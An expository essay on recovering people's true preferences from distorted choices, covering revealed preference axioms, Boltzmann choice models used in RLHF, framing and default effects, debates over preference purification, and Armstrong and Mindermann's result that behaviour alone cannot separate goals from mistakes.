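# Recovering People's True Preferences from Distorted Choices

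## What revealed preference assumes and what "true preferences" can mean

Revealed preference means inferring what people want from what they choose. Economists use it to estimate demand and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off, and engineers use similar methods to teach AI systems what people value. The inference can fail because people sometimes choose things by mistake, because a box on a form was already ticked, or because taking the better option would have looked greedy. Recovering a person's "true preferences" from such choices requires knowing what the inference assumes and deciding which preferences count as true.

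### From choices to a ranking

A preference is a comparison, such as ranking tea above coffee. Economists usually work with an ordering of all the options and assume that it is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other (ties are fine). Transitive means that someone who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, also ranks tea at least as high as water. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, define a preference as a complete and transitive relation. A utility function *u* represents a preference if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person ranks x at least as high as y.

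A utility function expresses a ranking in numbers. If only the ranking matters, assigning 3, 2 and 1 to tea, coffee and water is equivalent to assigning 100, 7 and 1. For the gaps between the numbers to be meaningful too, we need richer evidence, typically choices among gambles, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to use in the 1940s.

Before the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure, and utility meant the quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure that quantity accurately and argued that economists should use rankings instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to "start anew", "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He wanted to define preference by choice, without reference to mental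 states.

Economists kept Samuelson's technique, but most did not accept his view that a preference is just a pattern of choice. On that view, nobody can choose against their own preferences, so there is nothing to recover. Calling a choice distorted only makes sense if we compare it with some standard other than the choice itself.

Revealed preference infers that a person preferred what they chose to everything else that was available. For example, a consumer who buys bundle x when bundle y was also affordable reveals a preference for x over y (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Samuelson attached one condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if x is revealed preferred to y on one occasion, y should not be revealed preferred to x on another.

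Purchases of just two baskets can violate the assumption that a shopper chooses by a fixed ranking. Suppose apples cost €1 and loaves €2, and a shopper spends €10 on two apples and four loaves. Four apples and two loaves would have cost only €8, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the basket with more bread. The next week the prices swap, and the same shopper spends €10 on four apples and two loaves, although the basket with more bread now costs €8. The shopper has now chosen each basket over the other when the other was cheaper. No fixed ranking that places more food above less can produce both purchases.

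Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition in 1950 to longer loops (x over y, y over z, z over x). In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that, for a finite list of purchases, a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's condition holds exactly when some utility function exists that all the purchases maximise. Passing this test does not show that purchases reflect a shopper's true preferences, since a shopper misled by the same false label every week will pass. Even without false labels, a finite record can fit very different preferences. Chambers and colleagues imagine a subject who always prefers the larger of two numbers and chooses from pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of choices, an experimenter can still find a preference that fits them all and ranks 0 above 1. To get estimates that converge on the subject's actual ranking, Chambers and colleagues add conditions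 from outside the data, chiefly that the subject prefers more to less.

### Allowing for error

People also waver. Offer the same person the same two desserts ten times and the answers may split seven to three, which a strict reading of the weak axiom counts as incoherence. The usual remedy is to let the better option win more often instead of always. The most common version in machine learning is the Boltzmann choice rule, with a name borrowed from statistical mechanics:

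$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-b\,(u(A) - u(B)))}$$

The number *b*, often written β, is the "rationality parameter". If b = 1, u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 1, the person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the gap in utility widens from 1 to 3, the probability rises to 95%. When b = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option, whatever the two are worth. As *b* grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that in this limit each choice becomes a constraint that the chosen option is worth at least as much as every alternative, which is Samuelson's inference.

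The analyst applies the rule in reverse, inferring utilities from choices. If a person took A on 73 occasions out of 100, the gap in utility is about 1, provided that *b* is 1. The choices depend only on *b* multiplied by the gap, so the analyst cannot distinguish this case from a gap of 2 with *b* = ½. A wrong guess for *b* distorts the estimated utilities, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting *b* too high is especially harmful, presumably because every slip then counts as strong evidence of what the person wants.

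Two machine-learning methods use this rule. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical description of what a person wants, that would make the person's behaviour in a task sensible. Its probabilistic versions treat the behaviour as a Boltzmann choice from all the courses of action the person could have taken.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and then train the model to produce outputs that score well. The fitting typically uses the two-option rule above, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry or Luce model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the fitting as maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model, a procedure familiar to economists.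 It also cautions that when the people comparing outputs have different tastes, the fitted reward function is a kind of compromise among them that depends on how developers sampled and combined the comparisons.

The rule allows for random error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed *b* treats every departure from a person's preferences as uniform noise, whereas cognitive biases push choices in a particular direction. Suppose that A is better for each of a hundred people, but they receive a form with B already ticked and eighty of them leave it ticked. With *b* = 1, the analyst concludes that B beats A by ln(80/20), or about 1.4 units. Another ten thousand forms would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Beyond Preferences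 in AI Alignment* that framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities are systematic, and that noisy rationality does not describe them.

### Frames, missing facts and the last apple

The ticked box is an example of a frame, a feature of a choice's presentation that doesn't change the available outcomes. Organ donation rules also use frames. Some countries register people as donors unless they opt out, while others register only those who opt in. People can choose whether to be donors under both rules, but the default affects many people's decisions.

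Incomplete information limits what a choice reveals about preferences. A shopper who has never heard that fluoride prevents cavities buys the cheaper toothpaste without it. The purchase reveals which tube the shopper prefers, given their beliefs, but almost nothing about how much they mind having cavities.

People may also want something but not want to be the one who chooses it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna is offered a basket with only an apple left in it. She declines out of politeness, but would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. An analyst who saw only the first choice would conclude that she would rather have no fruit than an apple. But what she dislikes is taking the last piece, and she might have enjoyed the apple if the host had put it on her plate.

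Erna violates the weak axiom because she picks the apple over nothing when the basket also holds an orange, but picks nothing over the apple when it doesn't. Few people would call that a mistake. The toothpaste buyer is making a mistake, yet can go a lifetime without violating the axiom. Consistency is therefore a poor test of whether a choice is mistaken, and telling mistaken choices from reasonable ones takes other evidence.

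Choices are still useful data. They are plentiful, and asking people what they want (their stated preferences) has problems too. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively by making choices than by writing instructions. The advantage was greatest among those whose behaviour departed most from the textbook model of choice.

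### Candidates for the title of "true preference"

A true preference, in the widest sense, is the ranking of outcomes that an analyst thinks should count. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, defined the term more precisely in a 1977 essay. A person's *manifest* preferences are those their behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless logic or strong passing emotion. Their *true* preferences are those they would have if they knew "all the relevant factual information", reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind that best favours rational choice.

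Harsanyi had a reason for building the standard out of the person's own wants. He held to what he called preference autonomy: in deciding what is good or bad for someone, the final criterion can only be that individual's wants and preferences. People do want things that are bad for them, he granted. But he could make sense of saying so only if it meant that the want clashes with the same person's preferences at some deeper level. (He also refused to count sadism, envy, resentment and malice towards any measure of social good, however true they might be by his definition.)

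His definition combines several corrections that an analyst may be able to make only one at a time. The easiest is to supply missing facts, which yields what Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, calls informed preferences: what a person would want if they were rational and informed. Gabriel, who is discussing what an AI system should aim at, sees the appeal of this standard because many bad choices come from ignorance and poor reasoning, but he also sees two problems. The analyst has to correct the observed behaviour, so the exercise is no longer purely empirical. And a fully informed person could still want almost anything, including their own harm. The Stanford entry adds a more practical difficulty, that there seems to be no easy way to infer someone's idealised preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances.

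A different standard is what the person endorses on reflection. People have preferences about their preferences. An addict may prefer not to want to smoke, even without learning anything new about tobacco. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adapts this standard for AI systems that interact with someone over a long period, by asking whether the person, looking back at the end, still supports how things went. The paper acknowledges that the answer depends on when the person is asked. A worse problem is that hardship may lead someone to sincerely endorse, on reflection, a life that nobody should have had to accept. Amartya Sen observed that people with little opportunity and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation.

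That worry leads some writers to use what makes a person's life go better as the standard, instead of the person's preferences. Gabriel lists health, security, education, relationships and self-worth among the usual components, and thinks people disagree about these less than philosophers' disputes suggest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a reason to favour such a standard when it notes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. But the standard risks paternalism, because an analyst who measures well-being can overrule every preference a person has, including the considered ones. Many considered preferences also aren't about the person's own well-being, as when people give up comfort for their children or for a cause.

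Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, doubts that there are true preferences to recover. Suppose you win a competition and may take €100 for certain or a 50–50 chance of €250 or nothing. If you see both options as gains, you may prefer either one. If you see the €100 as already yours, the gamble looks less attractive because you could lose that money. You might therefore gamble under one description but not the other. Sugden thinks it is a mistake to ask which choice reveals your true preference, because neither description is the correct one. Rational choice theory requires you to act on a consistent ranking, but many rankings are consistent, and the theory doesn't determine which is yours. Sugden prefers to say that an analyst who derives a consistent ranking from inconsistent choices for public decision-makers is constructing a usable measure, and should acknowledge the judgement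 involved. *Nudging to donate organs* considers the similar possibility that people have no complete preference about donation and simply follow what they take the default to recommend.

Sugden's objection seems right about the prize but much weaker about the toothpaste. A toothpaste buyer who is told about fluoride will probably say, without being asked, that the purchase was a mistake. The idea of a true preference may well make more sense for some distortions than for others.

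The candidates can also disagree about a single person. Imagine a woman who buys "light" cigarettes every day because she believes they are safer than the ordinary brand, which she thinks tastes better. Her manifest preference is for the light ones. If she learned that they are no safer, she would switch to the ordinary brand, knowing the risks and accepting them, so that is her informed preference. But ask her on a quiet evening what she would like to want, and she says she wishes she had no craving at all. Her well-being would usually side with the quiet evening. Make her ninety and mortally ill, though, and giving up may bring her only the misery of withdrawal, while she still wishes, out of pride, to die a non-smoker. (Harsanyi's own verdict turns on whether a craving counts as one of those strong emotions that hinder rational choice.)

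An analyst who only corrects a smoker's false beliefs will give her the ordinary brand. One who asks for her considered judgement will give her nicotine patches, and a doctor concerned with her comfort in her last weeks might give her a lighter. Each could apply the chosen method without error, and a lifetime record of her cigarette purchases would not settle which of them was right. This is a small example of a limit that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann established in 2018, which is that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from the mistakes the person makes in pursuing it.

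## How to tell a mistaken choice from a reasonable one

An analyst who suspects that a choice is misleading needs evidence beyond the choice itself, such as what the chooser knew at the time and whether they still stand by the decision after seeing what was odd about it.

### One disease, two descriptions

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option, A. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while under Program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that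 all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, C.

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A is the same programme as C, and B is the same as D. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have answered differently if they had read the other version. This violates description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the options should lead to the same choice.

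The answers therefore cannot all come from fixed rankings that put one programme above the other, but this doesn't show which answers are mistaken. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that the gamble also saves 200 people on average. Someone who cares only about the average is indifferent and can choose either programme under either description. For everyone else there may be a wrong answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether the description in terms of deaths made people too willing to gamble or the one in terms of survivors made them too cautious.

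### Five warning signs

Analysts seldom have a second group of people who saw the same options described differently. For ordinary records of behaviour, *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five circumstances in which choices are more likely to depart from people's real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices over time. Most of the paper's evidence comes from American workplace retirement plans, where employees decide whether to join, how much to pay in and which funds to buy.

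A passive choice is the outcome you get by doing nothing. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for the company's plan, 25% to 43% had joined after six months. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. People who keep a default may well approve of it, but they may also be putting off a change they mean to make, or taking the default as expert advice.

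Complexity makes people more likely to keep the default or choose options that are easy to understand. Across a set of retirement plans, the share of employees who joined was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu. When two firms offered non-participants a single package with the contribution rate and investments already filled in, participation rose by 10 to 22 points, although all the old options were still available. Decisions about the distant future are complex in a different way, because people have to forecast. A worker who saves little may care little about old age or may not expect medical bills to rise, and the savings record looks the same in both cases.

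People learn to pay a credit card bill on time by paying a few late fees, but they can't practise retiring. They also seem to learn little from other people's misfortunes. After Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and their employees lost retirement savings that they had invested heavily in company shares, workers at other American firms hardly reduced their holdings in their own employers.

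Marketing can also lead people to pay extra for no added benefit. Index funds that track the S&P 500 all hold essentially the same shares, yet the most expensive charge about ten times as much as the cheapest, and better customer service doesn't explain the difference. Choosing an expensive fund therefore probably doesn't reflect an investor's true preference. Beshears and colleagues are less sure that people who buy Coke but prefer Pepsi in blind tastings are making a mistake, since the brand itself may add to the pleasure.

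Choices over time can contradict each other even when the options stay the same. Suppose a task costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units one period later. A person with *present bias* gives full weight to whatever happens now and multiplies everything later by a fraction β, here ½. (The full model also discounts each further period by a factor δ, which the example sets to 1.) When she plans the task in advance, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so the task looks worthwhile:

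$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = 1$$

When the day comes, the cost is immediate and she puts the task off:

$$-4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = -1$$

A person can plan every week to do a task and never do it. Her behaviour reveals both a preference for doing the task and a preference for not doing it, and Beshears and colleagues conclude that choosing between them takes an extra assumption about which one counts. This problem arises even when people discount the future at a consistent rate. American households save as if they discounted the future by about 5% a year, but a 40-year-old's annual risk of dying was about 0.2%, so that risk explains little of their impatience. Whether the rest deserves any respect is a moral question.

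A warning sign is only a reason to look more closely. An employee who stays out of the pension plan may be paying off credit card debt at 20% interest first, which can be sensible.

### When the wording is evidence

McKenzie and colleagues doubt that even a plain inconsistency, such as answering a reworded question differently, shows that anyone has made a mistake. One reason is that speakers do not choose their words at random, so people learn something from the wording. In one experiment, participants were given a full cup and an empty one, and poured water from one into the other until both held the same amount. When the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup", they were more likely to hand over the one that had been full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the water level has fallen, even though "half full" would have been just as true.

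Patients can learn something from how a doctor describes a treatment. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive, when they could have said that 15% die, probably thinks well of the treatment or knows that the alternatives are worse. A patient who finds the first description more encouraging is using that evidence. In a laboratory, the experimenter picks the wording at random, so it isn't evidence about the treatment, but participants bring habits that serve them well with doctors.

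McKenzie and colleagues describe a test of whether such inferences cause framing effects. People rated a basketball player as more valuable after reading that he "made 40% of shots" than after reading that he "missed 60%". A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower after reading "made". A third group saw the player's full record, 40% made and 60% missed, together with one of these guesses. They too rated him more highly if the guess came from someone who had read "made". Nobody in the third group had read a one-sided description, so the inference was enough to reproduce the effect.

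Participants who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew what a typical player scores, but they were as sensitive as anyone to the wording of a medical question. Analysts can use the same method. If people stop responding to the wording once they have the missing fact, they were probably using the wording as a hint.

This argument does little to explain the disease problem. Each version describes both programmes in the same terms, so readers would somehow have to infer from the mention of lives saved that the certain programme is better than the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established this. Other psychologists have proposed that the options the students saw were not equivalent. "200 people will be saved" might mean *at least* 200, for example, and in one study the effect disappeared when the experimenter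 added that 400 people would not be saved. McKenzie and colleagues think this explanation is limited, because similar effects occur with gambles for money, where nobody would read a sure $500 as "at least $500".

### When there is no ranking to violate

Their other reason is that a person's preferences may be incomplete. The textbook model allows someone to be exactly indifferent between two options, but adding a single cent to either one should then make them prefer it. People often have no such exact point of indifference. For example, someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having a precise price at which they would stop wanting to buy it.

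McKenzie and colleagues give a numerical example, which is easier to follow with flats. Suppose a tenant scores flats for quiet and for light, and cares between two and three times as much about quiet. A flat that scores *x* for quiet and *y* for light is then worth *wx* + *y*, where the weight *w* can be anything from 2 to 3. Compare a flat that scores (5, 5) with one that scores (4, 6):

$$(5w + 5) - (4w + 6) = w - 1$$

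The difference is between 1 and 2, so the first flat is better whatever the exact weight. Now compare it with a brighter flat that scores (4, 7.5):

$$(5w + 5) - (4w + 7.5) = w - 2.5$$

This could be anything from −0.5 to +0.5, so her values do not determine which flat is better. She is not indifferent either. If she were, raising the second flat's light score from 7.5 to 7.6 would make it the better one, but the difference would then be *w* − 2.6, which could still be positive or negative. The second flat is clearly better only if its light score is above 8, and clearly worse only if it is below 7.

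Suppose an estate agent emphasizes the quiet and she takes the first flat. If he had emphasized the light, she would have taken the second. Her choice depends on what he emphasizes, but neither flat conflicts with anything she values. An analyst who concluded from the first choice that *w* must exceed 2.5 would be mistaking the agent's emphasis for her preference.

Rankings can also have gaps because values conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student who felt a duty to leave the country and fight the Nazis, but also a duty to stay home with his mother. It would be odd to insist that he already truly preferred one and that choosing the other would have been a mistake.

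Still, some combinations of choices are mistaken even when preferences are incomplete. Suppose the tenant exchanges the (4, 7.5) flat for the (5, 5) one, and later exchanges that for one that scores (4, 7.1). Each exchange is defensible on its own, but she ends up with a flat that is darker than her first and no quieter.

Tversky and Kahneman produced the same kind of result with money. They asked people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. That combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses.

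Decision theorists call the worse combination *dominated*. Anyone who prefers more money to less makes a mistake by choosing it, whatever their other tastes. A dominated choice is therefore much better evidence of a mistake than an inconsistent one. McKenzie and colleagues accept that people make such errors in laboratories but doubt that the errors matter much elsewhere.

### What people say about their own inconsistencies

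Another approach is to show people their conflicting choices and ask what they think. Kahneman and Tversky reported that respondents were typically puzzled, and wished to give consistent answers even though both of their original answers still attracted them. They published no figures on this, but according to McKenzie and colleagues, Deborah Frisch did in 1993. Among people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said that the two versions should be treated the same. The rest, about a third in the first experiment and half in the second, did not think they had made an error.

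In one of their own experiments, McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market. Participants rated it once when it was described as "85% lean" and once when it was described as "15% fat", and 45% of them gave different ratings. The experimenters then showed them the two descriptions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and invited them to change their ratings. Only 15% of all participants changed a rating, mostly to make the two match, so at least two-thirds of those who had given different ratings left them unchanged.

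The participants also judged how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had rated it differently gave an average of 6.4, just on the reasonable side, and the others gave 3.3. Everyone then read one argument for description invariance and one against it. Afterwards, only 2% changed their ratings of the beef, and the average judgement moved slightly in favour of inconsistency, from 4.7 to 5.4.

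The beef experiment reveals less about preferences than it might seem to, because participants were estimating a fact about the market, which a description can hint at. The disease problem is a better test, and McKenzie and colleagues used a slightly modified version in which each participant read both descriptions. When the wording was about lives saved, 71% chose the certain programme, compared with 55% when it was about deaths. About 20% of participants showed the framing effect in their own pair of answers. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), these people rated answering differently at 1.3 on average, compared with 0.1 among everyone else. Arguments for and against made virtually no difference. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a fairly hard comprehension question, so they may not hold for people who found the arguments confusing.

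Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got rather different results in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They count a violation of a rule as a mistake if the person would not stand by the violation after understanding both the rule and the choices that broke it. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw six standard axioms of choice, including transitivity, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. For each axiom, they decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the axiom or to make it themselves, knowing that the result might determine their pay. They opted for the axiom about 85% of the time. To check that participants weren't just agreeing with whatever they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity,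 for instance, someone who ranks A above B and B above C would have to take C over A. Participants accepted these reversed rules only about 10% of the time.

The second stage had 33 choices between lotteries, based on problems that had led people to make mistakes in earlier studies. In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. For example, a participant might choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 when a 20% chance of $7 was also available, but reverse that choice when it wasn't. Erna did much the same when she took the apple only if the basket also held an orange. She was being polite, but it is hard to see how politeness could explain switching lotteries. Participants could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

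Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of the 468 conflicts with the six axioms, and dropped the axiom and kept their choices in only 13%. They left 37% unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of these, since the share left unresolved rose from 31% at participants' first opportunity to revise a violation of a given axiom to 40% at their last, but a difference of that size could be chance.

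The results varied a lot between axioms. Participants made their choices consistent 79% of the time when they had given different answers to the same question, and 78% of the time when an irrelevant extra option had changed their choice. They did so only 34% of the time when they had violated *independence*, a central axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Independence requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in place of A.

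A follow-up with 500 people online casts further doubt on independence. When participants' lottery choices conflicted with the axiom they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time. They did so just as often when they had accepted the axiom's absurd opposite, so it would be rash to treat every violation of independence as a mistake. There is a much stronger case for calling a choice a mistake if it changes when the question is repeated.

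Many people revised their choices here, but few changed their ratings of the beef. This must be partly because the experiments tested different rules: Nielsen and Rehbeck did not test description invariance. Their lotteries also came with exact prizes and probabilities, so there was no doctor or butcher whose wording might have conveyed information.

The experiments also differed in the order of events. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach, in which people first endorse an axiom in the abstract, from experiments that confront people directly with their choices. People who have just accepted a rule may feel some pressure to follow it. Nielsen and Rehbeck see an advantage in this, because participants are in effect following their own advice and not an expert's. They also mention a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Tversky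 explained people's violations to them without first asking what they thought of the rule in general. Few people in that experiment revised their choices.

The percentages also have different bases. Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47% is a share of violations by people who had already accepted the rule. The 15% in the beef experiment is a share of all participants, including those who were consistent all along and those who saw nothing wrong with being inconsistent. An analyst who wants to know whether particular choices were mistaken should probably ask the people who made them rather than rely on either figure.

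### Is there a rational self to recover?

Asking people to revise their choices assumes that the revised ones are closer to what they really want. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) challenge that assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticize what they call preference purification, which treats inconsistent choices as errors and tries to work out what the person would have chosen with full information, unlimited attention and brainpower, and complete self-control. They argue that this approach models a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. There is no psychological evidence of such an agent, and the economists who rely on it don't explain how it would reason.

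In their examples, we can see that the choices are inconsistent but can't tell which one is right. Students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The first figure may be too high, or the second too low. In another study, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier. We can't tell from the time of day or the rules of logic whether they should have chosen the apple or the Mars bar.

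Infante and colleagues then imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact. SuperReasoner knows what cake does to the arteries and how much he would enjoy it, but there may be no correct formula for weighing the harm against the enjoyment. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he makes no error by following his inclination to take whatever is at the front, just as Joe does. He could make up the missing part of his ranking to complete it, but we could hardly call the result Joe's hidden preference.

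Some choices are clearly mistakes. Energy companies sell identical gas and electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. An analyst can reasonably assume that these customers would rather pay less, and so can rank the tariffs by price without guessing at anybody's tastes.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman at first defended a version of purification. He argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he would rather have the fruit, without assuming that he has an inner agent. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied that Joe's regrets depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had been in the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. If we asked Joe which of these moods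 represents his true self, his answer might also depend on his mood.

The same objection applies to Nielsen and Rehbeck's third stage, because a screen that shows people their own inconsistencies is also a context, and it draws their attention to consistency. I doubt the objection is decisive there.

When participants give two different answers to the same question and then pick one, they have at least told researchers which answer to act on, so researchers don't have to guess what a hidden self would prefer.

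Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, changed his mind and now agrees with Infante and colleagues about purification. He separates two kinds of case. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine and did not want poison, so correcting her belief is enough to show that she made a mistake by her own standards. Hausman's friend Mary, who is borderline diabetic, takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it in the morning. She knew what was in the mousse and what it might do to her, so there is no false belief to correct. Hausman sees no good reason to assume that her real preferences are the ones she has the next morning rather than the ones she had at dinner.

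Hausman still thinks a cafeteria should put the fruit at the front. He would justify this with generalisations about what is good for people, such as that fruit is healthier than mousse and that health is worth having. These don't hold for everyone, but they are good enough to support a measure that anyone can ignore by taking the mousse. This gives the cafeteria manager a workable policy, but one based on Mary's well-being instead of her preferences. It doesn't help an analyst who needs to know how Mary ranks the desserts, and on some evenings she may have no ranking.

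### Choosing a test

The same odd behaviour can have a harmless or a worrying cause, so it makes sense to test for the cause before correcting anything. The tests below can rule out some explanations, but they can't supply a ranking of preferences that a person doesn't have.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Test that helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The choice changes with the wording | The wording gives a hint; the person misread it; the person has no settled ranking | Give both descriptions and the missing background facts, then ask again. If the choice still varies, ask whether the person sees a mistake |
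| People keep whatever the default is | They approve of it; they are putting off a decision; they take it for advice | Remove the default and require a choice. Separately, tell people that the default is not a recommendation |
| Someone pays more for an identical product | Confusion or marketing; a benefit the analyst has overlooked | Show the prices and features side by side and let the person choose again |
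| Someone plans one thing and does another | Present bias; new information; a change of mind | Check whether anything relevant has changed, and offer a chance to commit in advance |
| An extra option changes the choice between the others | Confusion; a hint from the menu; manners, or discomfort at being the one who chooses | Explain the menu, then compare what people choose with how they feel when someone else decides |

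## What must be assumed before behaviour can reveal preferences

Suppose that Ruth eats cake every evening, although there is always salad in the fridge. Someone who knew nothing else about her could explain this in at least four ways:

- She likes cake better than salad and chooses what she likes.
- She hates cake and always picks the worst thing available.
- She wants nothing in particular and eats cake by rote.
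- She would rather have the salad but gives in to temptation.

Suppose Ruth chooses cake every night. She may like cake, she may be giving in to temptation, or she may always pick the worst thing. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching her for another year won't show which is right. But a friend who wants to help should bring cake if she likes it, and perhaps hide it if she is giving in to temptation. Most people would dismiss the idea that Ruth always picks the worst thing. They are surely right, but they are relying on what they believed about people before they met her.

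### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a theorem about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published in 2018). They describe a person's behaviour as a *policy* π, which lists what the person does in every possible situation. The person's reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* p takes a reward function and returns a policy. It includes everything that affects how the person's wants become actions, such as skill, habit and bias. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

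The analyst knows Ruth's policy π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and wants to find her reward function R. The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

Let p be the planner that returns Ruth's policy π for every reward function R, so that p(R) = π. Because p is compatible with any R, Ruth's behaviour rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that could produce π from some reward function is compatible with her behaviour.

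Armstrong and Mindermann call three compatible pairs degenerate. The reward function R<sub>π</sub> gives 1 to whatever Ruth actually does and 0 to everything else. The greedy planner p<sub>g</sub> takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the planner −p<sub>g</sub> takes the action with the lowest.

| Pair | Why it fits | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| (p<sub>g</sub>, R<sub>π</sub>) | The action with the highest reward is always the one she takes | Wants exactly what she does |
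| (−p<sub>g</sub>, −R<sub>π</sub>) | The action with the lowest reward is always the one she takes | Wants the opposite and fails every time |
| (p<sub>π</sub>, 0) | The planner p<sub>π</sub> returns her policy for any reward function, including one that is zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts by rote |

A machine that has to act for Ruth can't avoid the problem by being cautious. Suppose it serves her either cake or salad for dinner, and the dish she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other −1. *Regret* is the gap between the best result available and the one she gets. If the machine always serves the same dish, it risks a regret of 2 every evening. Tossing a coin lowers the expected regret to 1, and no other rule guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible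 for some reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often face this kind of ambiguity. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing a simple explanation fails here. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description.

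An example with invented numbers shows why it fails. Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's whole policy takes a million bits. Running the planner from any compatible pair on its reward function produces that policy, and the instruction to do so might take 100 bits. No compatible pair can then be shorter than 999,900 bits, because the pair plus the instruction would be a shorter program for the policy. We can build the pair in which Ruth acts by rote by taking the policy and adding "return this whatever the reward" and a reward function of zero. If those additions take 200 bits, no compatible pair, including a sensible account of Ruth, can be more than 300 bits shorter than this one.

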